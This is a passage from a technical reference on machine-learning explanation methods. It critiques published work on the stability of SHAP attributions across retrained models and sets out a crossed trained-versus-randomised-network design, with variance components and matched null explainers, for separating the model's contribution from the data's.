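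The paper makes a similar mistake about audits. It claims that when a proxy for a protected attribute, such as postcode, is correlated with an equally important feature, an audit of whether a model relies on the proxy is a coin flip. It says the result depends on the seed and "not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute". But a new seed produces a new model, whose actual reliance may differ. An auditor who finds that A relies heavily on $x_1$ is correct about A, even if a retrained model relies on it less.

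Because Shapley values are additive, averaging the SHAP values of 25 models for one input gives the exact SHAP values of a combined model that outputs their average prediction, provided all the calculations use the same background data. A lender who deployed that combined model could use the average as a faithful explanation, but DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged. The version of DASH in *The Attribution Impossibility* averages the sizes of the SHAP values, ignoring their signs, so it may not describe even the combined model. For example, two linear models with weights $(1.2, -0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 1.2)$ combine into one with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the average size of the weights is 0.7 for each feature.

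Even a confident ranking from DASH may not apply to a single model. To decide whether two features are tied, the paper calculates

$$Z = \frac{|\bar\varphi_j - \bar\varphi_k|}{s/\sqrt{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $\bar\varphi_j$ is the average importance of feature $j$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in importance between models. A value below 1.96 means a tie. For worst perimeter and worst area, the average difference is only about 0.15 of the standard deviation. With about 171 models, $Z$ would typically reach 1.96 and DASH would rank perimeter first, although about 44% of the individual models would still rely more on area.

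The paper takes a $Z$ above 1.96 to mean that rankings from single models are also stable, with at most about 2.5% of models reversing the order. But its formula for that share, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, gives 35% when $Z = 1.96$ and $M = 25$.

Small ensembles may not agree with each other either. For the same pair of features, the flip rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% for ensembles of 25, and to zero for ensembles of 50. The rate probably reached zero because the researchers had only 50 models, so every ensemble of 50 contained the same ones. Their formula suggests that an ensemble would need about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%.

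Reporting a range of importance for each feature shows how much accurate models can differ. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes model class reliance, which is the range from the lowest to the highest importance a feature has in any sufficiently accurate model. If we accept any linear model at least as accurate as A and B, the weight of $x_1$ can be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. A scientist can conclude from this range that the data do not determine the weight, and an auditor can see the need to examine the particular model.

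### Agreement between different kinds of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values for cases in which all five predicted the same class. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom XGBoost and the logistic regression both rated as likely to reoffend, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and the logistic regression gave the most weight to age.

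Two models can predict the same class while computing different functions. For independent features with mean 0, the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ both return a positive number at $(2, 1)$. The correct marginal Shapley values are $(2, 1)$ for the sum and $(1, 1)$ for the product. According to the paper, more data will not remove such differences, because a linear model cannot represent an interaction between features.

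It proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation over all pairs of $k$ models that make the same prediction:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(E_i(x), E_j(x)\big),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the explanation of model $i$. To validate it, the study computed the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. When the score was above 0.7, the probability of agreement was 89.2%. When it was below 0.5, the probability was 34.1%, barely above chance.

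The paper acknowledges that the thresholds came from the same datasets as these results, so the score may be less reliable on other datasets. The score also depends on the mix of models. With four tree-based models and one linear model, six of the ten pairs contain only tree-based models. If those pairs had a correlation of 0.9 and the other four had 0.5, the score would be 0.74, above the threshold for reporting an explanation "with confidence", even though the linear model's explanation is rather different.

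A high $R(x)$ suggests that another accurate model would receive a similar explanation. This is evidence about the structure that the data impose on accurate models, and the paper describes the score as measuring how consistently explanations reflect the "underlying data signal". It is not evidence that any of the explanations is faithful, since a null explainer can also score 1. A low score does not count against an explanation of the deployed model, since A and B have a score of $-1$ even though both explanations are exact.

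The argument for using the score is that presenting one model's explanation as the only correct one would be worse. That is a fair reason to calculate the score before choosing a model. After deployment, the score can serve as a warning not to treat the explanation as a fact about the world.

The study concludes that the disagreement comes from the type of model rather than from random variation in training. Its main evidence is a controlled test in which XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1. But XGBoost is deterministic unless it samples rows or features at random, as *The Attribution Impossibility* notes, and by default it does not. If the controlled test used the default settings, as the main experiment did, it compared identical models. Neural networks of the same type did disagree substantially in 34% of the study's comparisons,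 which the study attributes to randomness in training.

### Refitting on resampled data

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build stability directly into a feature's score. They draw a new training set from the original data with replacement, fit a model, and compute SHAP values for the cases left out. After repeating this many times, they score each feature by

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s},$$

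where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total importance is zero, $m$ is its median importance in the other runs, and $s$ is the standard deviation over all runs. The score rewards features that contribute often, strongly and consistently.

In one motivating example, three XGBoost models were trained on different splits of a dataset with 72 leukaemia patients and 7,129 measurements of gene activity. All three classified their test patients perfectly, but each had a different set of top three genes. Laboratory tests of candidate genes are expensive, so it makes sense to start with genes that keep appearing in the top three when the model is retrained.

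In a simulation with 1,000 features, ten of which carried a signal, RoSHAP used 1,000 refits and ranked eight of the ten in the top 12. Ordinary SHAP values from one model ranked five of them there and gave zero to the one with the strongest signal. Xiang and colleagues count this as a failure to identify an important predictor. The zero does misdescribe the data, but it is the correct attribution if that model never used the feature. The simulation therefore supports RoSHAP as a way to find signals in data, but does not test whether it describes any model correctly.

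The score can also undervalue a feature because it has a near-copy. Suppose each refit randomly gives one of two copies an importance of 1 and the other 0. Each copy then has $P_0 = 0.5$, $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, for a score of 1. A third feature with a median importance of 0.5 in every set of refits and a standard deviation of 0.05 would score 5, although all three have the same average importance. A scientist who kept only the highest-scoring features might discard both copies and lose the information they share.

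Xiang and colleagues also applied the method to photographs, refitting an image classifier 50 times. For a picture of a ship, the patch that received the most credit was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. The combined map highlighted mainly the ship. They suggest that such maps can help diagnose errors by showing whether the model attends to the right region. But if the first classifier relied on the water, the combined map would hide a fault that its user needs to know about.

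## Separating the model's contribution from the data's

Testers usually check for the causes of a high stability score one at a time, but each check is inconclusive on its own. Shuffling the time steps lowers the score for both a good network and a random one. Randomising the weights may leave the score unchanged even though the explanations have changed completely. Using both controls in one experiment resolves some of this ambiguity.

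### Crossing the two controls

The tester calculates the stability score for four combinations of network and data. The network is either the trained one or a copy with random weights, and the data is either the original or a version whose structure the tester has destroyed, for example by shuffling the time steps. The explainer and the distance measure stay the same. The tester reruns the explainer with several seeds for each combination, and also uses several random networks and several shuffles.

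Crossing the two factors to divide up a stability score is this reference's own synthesis of published work, as are the definitions and reading rules below. Adebayo and colleagues introduced weight randomisation, and Sengupta and colleagues discussed scores for shuffled time indices. Hwang and colleagues varied the training and explainer seeds separately, but they note that their comparisons are not a full factorial experiment, which would cover every combination. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) retrained networks that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), randomised their weights and altered their inputs, but in separate experiments. Heap and colleagues' study of sparse autoencoders comes close to covering three of the four cells, because it compared trained and random language models and added a control with meaningless word codes.

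Let $S$ be the average score in a cell, with $T$ or $R$ for the trained or randomised network and $O$ or $D$ for original or destroyed structure. Then

$$\text{data effect} = \tfrac12\big[(S_{TO}-S_{TD})+(S_{RO}-S_{RD})\big],$$

$$\text{model effect} = \tfrac12\big[(S_{TO}-S_{RO})+(S_{TD}-S_{RD})\big],$$

$$\text{interaction} = (S_{TO}-S_{RO})-(S_{TD}-S_{RD}).$$

The interaction measures how much the model effect depends on the data. The numbers in this example are invented:

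| | Original data | Shuffled data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Randomised network | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The average data effect is 0.44, the average model effect is 0.04 and the interaction is 0.02. A network that has learned nothing scores 0.85 on the same data, so the trained network's score of 0.90 is very weak evidence about the model, including whether it reasons consistently.

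Even the 0.04 may be noise. If independent runs within a cell have a standard deviation $s$, and each cell has $n$ runs, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$ for either average effect and $2s/\sqrt n$ for the interaction. With $s = 0.05$ and five runs per cell, the standard errors are 0.022 and 0.045, so neither the model effect nor the interaction is clearly different from zero. With 25 runs per cell, the standard error of the model effect falls to 0.01. For the random-network cells, this means using 25 different networks, because rerunning the explainer 25 times on one network would not measure how much random networks differ.

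Repeating the runs can take a long time. One of Hwang and colleagues' KernelSHAP runs, on 9,000 credit cases, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, five runs for each of two networks would take about ten days. Reordering the finished explanations to fill the shuffled cells would add almost no time.

An explainer without randomness avoids the reruns. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* uses SHAP for logistic regression, which always returns the same explanation for a given model, so any variation on a fixed data split comes from the models. Other ways of removing noise can change what the explainer measures. Hwang and colleagues summarised the background data by a few cluster centres, which made reruns agree much better. But for a decision tree on the credit data, 89% of these explanations differed from one based on the full background by more than the study's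 reference value for the top three features, compared with 6% for ordinary random backgrounds.

### Variance components

The four-cell design has two settings for each factor. A larger study may include many networks, inputs and explainer seeds, and a variance-components model extends the same idea to them. It treats each measurement as a sum of random contributions, for example

$$Y_{imr} = \mu + a_i + b_m + (ab)_{im} + e_{imr},$$

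where $a_i$ belongs to input $i$, $b_m$ to network $m$, $(ab)_{im}$ to that particular combination, and $e_{imr}$ to run $r$ of the explainer. If the contributions are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total:

$$\sigma^2_Y = \sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_{ab} + \sigma^2_e .$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total that comes from real differences between the things being measured:

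$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) over the ordinary correlation coefficient, which ignores systematic shifts. Suppose three inputs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in one run and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in another. The correlation is 1. The variance between inputs is 0.04 and the variance between runs is 0.045, so the ICC is only $0.04/0.085 = 0.47$.

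The analyst has to decide which differences count as real. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) applies a coefficient of this kind to the evaluation of machine-learning systems and counts differences between test sentences as real. If an analyst of attributions likewise counts differences between inputs, $\sigma^2_a$ goes in the numerator, and an edge detector could get a high ICC because it treats each picture the same way every time. To answer a question about the model, the analyst needs $\sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_{ab}$ in the numerator, since both terms are zero when replacing the network makes no difference.

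In the invented table, the data condition accounts for 99% of the variation between the four cells and the model for 0.8%. These shares apply only to that table. The data's share would have been smaller with a milder disturbance than a full shuffle.

Work on image attributions has mostly applied such statistics to the tests of explanations. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied tests that delete pixels in order of importance. They used one network, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, four explainers and an edge detector, and asked whether a test ranks the explainers the same way on every image. Their statistic was Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of the ICC:

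$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. The highest value was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum.

Including the edge detector had raised that value from 0.37 because the edge detector consistently ranked low. This made the test look more reliable without making it any better at ranking the real explainers. But when Tomsett and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first, the edge detector ranked among the best.

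They conclude that the sources of variation are very hard to separate because the model, the explainer and the test are tightly coupled. Their experiment could not separate these sources because it used a single network and explainers they treated as deterministic. Later papers use the same approach. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of the reliability checks to newer measures, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the network is trained to raise alpha. A higher alpha for the retrained network would not make the test more reliable for the original one.

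*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) comes closer to a full decomposition. It covers four variants of an autoencoder, with three training seeds for each and several snapshots of every training run. The variant accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance in two standard benchmark scores. The paper notes that its measure is not a true ICC, and the difference matters at such low values. Even if the four variants were identical, their averages would differ by chance, with a variance about a third of the variance between seeds. If snapshots added no variance, this alone would give the variant a share of about 25%.

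### Similar explanations with unstable scores

The evaluation can be unstable even when the explanation is not. For sparse autoencoders, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined the automatic scoring described earlier, in which a second language model tests the first one's description of a latent. These explanations are sentences rather than attributions, but the statistical problem is the same. The study changed one part of the procedure at a time. For the language model Pythia-160M, two of its four scores gave these results:

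| What changed | Mean similarity of descriptions | ICC, simulation score | ICC, detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Language model writing it | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Random draw of example texts | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Collection of texts | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The detection score measures how well the second model separates activating texts from others. Redrawing the examples changed the descriptions less than changing the writer did, but it made the scores far less reliable. For one latent, five draws produced almost identical descriptions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

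Van der Ben and colleagues blame the texts used for scoring, but chance differences between those texts cannot be the whole cause. The mean simulation score over about 240 latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, whereas independent sampling for each latent should move the mean by only about 0.02. Something must have affected each draw as a whole, perhaps a shared set of test texts or a fault in the scoring. Such a shift counts as unreliability in the ICC.

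A low ICC can also mean that the latents hardly differ. Within a draw, detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so small fluctuations were enough to scramble the ranking. The study also acknowledges that a latent may score differently on encyclopaedia articles and computer code because it is specialised.

Its main finding is that choices in the scoring procedure account for more variance than the type of autoencoder, which accounts for at most 15%. The percentages are rough. The random draw's share of the variance in one simulation score is 59% in the text but 50% in the detailed results. The shares of the five sources also add up to about 100%, which leaves no variance for differences between latents, even though the statistical model includes them. The model also omits interactions between factors, and the experiments covered only some combinations of factors.

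A tester who adds a faithfulness score to the four-cell design should therefore repeat that score, not just check that the explanations look alike.

### What can distort the comparison

Attributions for the two networks may differ in scale. Suppose the trained network's explanations have an average drift of 1, which gives a score of 0.50. If the random network behaves the same way but its outputs are ten times smaller, its drift is 0.1 and its score is 0.91. The apparent model effect of −0.41 comes entirely from the difference in scale. Rescaling both networks' attributions to the same average length before computing distances removes this error.

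A mismatched reference value can hide changes in the same way. To judge whether two SHAP runs were far apart, Hwang and colleagues used the expected distance between random vectors whose entries add up to $T = 0.4$:

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{q^2}{r}-\frac{(1-q)^2}{d-r}\right).$$

Here $r$ of the $d$ features hold a share $q$ of the total on average, and a larger $\kappa$ means less random variation. With $d = 10$, $r = 2$, $q = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 10$, the reference distance is about 0.14. If the absolute attributions for a confident prediction add up to only 0.04, two explanations of it can be at most 0.08 apart, so even a complete reversal would count as stable. In their experiments, the share of run pairs above the distance reference rounded to 0%, but the share above the reference for the top three features reached 49% for one network on the credit data.

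The random network may also be smoother than the trained one, since training can create sharp boundaries between classes. Its explanations would then be steady because its response hardly varies. In the invented table, the fall from 0.85 to 0.42 after shuffling shows that the random network's explanations do vary between distant inputs, so a flat response cannot be the whole reason for the 0.85. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, instead of drawing new ones, keeps their sizes the same. A network trained on shuffled labels is also a useful comparison because it has learned a complicated function. The tester should report how much the chosen network's output changes over the same pairs of inputs.

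The architecture affects both rows. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares heatmaps for glaucoma diagnosis between networks trained on different parts of the data. Median correlations were mostly between 0 and 0.25 for the VGG19 and InceptionV3 architectures and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. Trained Xception networks may really agree more, or the architecture may produce similar maps whatever the weights are. Comparing heatmaps from Xception networks with random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

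Destroying structure can also create inputs unlike anything the network was trained on. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph, for example, may make the explanations erratic for this reason, and the data effect will then look too large. For time series, the tester can avoid this by reordering the finished explanations instead of the inputs. For images, the tester can compare explanations of unrelated real photographs instead of neighbouring video frames.

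Finally, a faithful explanation may be no more stable for a trained network than for a random one. In the earlier autoregressive example, learned and random weights gave the same stability score, although each explanation described its own model exactly. The tester should therefore also compare the trained and random networks' explanations of the same inputs. If their similarity is low and the model effect is near zero, the weights affect the explanations but not their stability.

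A faithful explanation can even score worse than a less faithful one when the score compares retrained models. The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* implies this for correlated features.

### Null explainers with matching smoothness

A comparison with a null explainer is only as informative as the null. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, compared explainers for networks that assign maps of global temperature to the correct decade. Because their measures had different scales, they converted each to a skill score. For measures whose best value is 0, this is

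$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{q_m}{q_r},$$

where $q_m$ is the explainer's result and $q_r$ that of a random explanation. On stability, every explainer had a skill between 0.85 and 0.93.

Uniform random noise is easy to beat on a stability test. An explainer with a sensitivity of 0.10 has a skill of 0.90 against noise with a sensitivity of 1.00, but only 0.17 against a smooth null with a sensitivity of 0.12. Against a constant explanation, $q_r$ is zero and the skill is undefined.

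For a time series, the tester can build a matched null from the explanations themselves. A Fourier transform splits each feature's attribution over time into waves of different frequencies. The tester shifts each wave by a random amount, using the same shifts for all features, and adds the waves back together. The mean squared step between neighbouring explanations stays the same, apart from a small error where the ends of the series meet, but the peaks no longer coincide with the inputs that produced them. For images, the null can be a heatmap from a different photograph, or random noise blurred until its neighbouring pixels are as strongly correlated as those of the real maps.

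By construction, a matched null scores about as well on stability as the real explainer, which confirms that the score does not depend on whether the explanations fit their inputs. The null is most useful in tests that remove features, because those tests can favour smooth maps and the null gets the same advantage. If removing the features highlighted by the real explanation harms the model's predictions clearly more than removing those highlighted by the null, smoothness does not explain the difference.

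### Testing the trained network directly

No analysis of the four cells can establish that an explanation is correct. If an explainer reversed the sign of every attribution, all distances and cosine similarities between its explanations would stay the same, and so would every cell, effect and comparison between networks. The same would be true if the explainer always swapped the scores of two features, for example by giving income's score to postcode and postcode's to income.

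Detecting these errors requires the outputs of the trained network. Take $f(x_1,x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$, lower one feature at random by 1, and compute infidelity, the mean squared error in the predicted change:

| Attribution | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Correct, $(2,1)$ | 0 |
| Swapped, $(1,2)$ | 1 |
| Signs reversed, $(-2,-1)$ | 10 |

The tester must not retrain the model for this test, and has to state which changes to the input count.

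Arends and colleagues' ECG study shows how much the results of such a test can differ from those of the other controls. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses and compared 12 explainers. SmoothGrad was the most consistent across retrained networks, with a mean correlation of 0.82. In a test on one network, SmoothGrad's maps also kept some correlation with the originals after all the weights were randomised. Both results would make a tester suspect that the maps mostly reflect the shape of a heartbeat.

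But SmoothGrad did best when the researchers replaced the 30% of each recording that an explainer scored highest with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus noise. With SmoothGrad, the networks' area under the ROC curve fell from above 0.95 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. With most other explainers it fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, and with Grad-CAM only to 0.92.

So an explainer can retain some structure from the data and still find the parts of the input that a network needs. A matched null would make the evidence stronger, because each recording was a single representative heartbeat, and a fixed map that always marked its main spike might have done similar damage.

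### Permitted conclusions

In this table, "similar" and "different" describe how the trained and random networks' explanations of the same inputs compare. The first four rows assume the tester has matched the scales and run enough repeats to separate the effects from noise.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Large data effect, model effect near zero, explanations similar | The score mostly reflects the data. The explanations show little of what the network learned. |
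| Large data effect, model effect near zero, explanations different | The score mostly reflects the data. The explanations depend on the weights but may still be wrong. |
| Clear positive model effect | The trained network's explanations are steadier than the random network's. They may still be wrong. |
| High scores in all four cells | The explainer is nearly constant or the outputs are nearly flat. |
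| Reruns differ as much as the cells do | None until the tester has reduced the noise. |
| Trained network's explanations clearly beat a matched null on a faithfulness test | The explanations describe this network for the changes tested, whatever their stability. |
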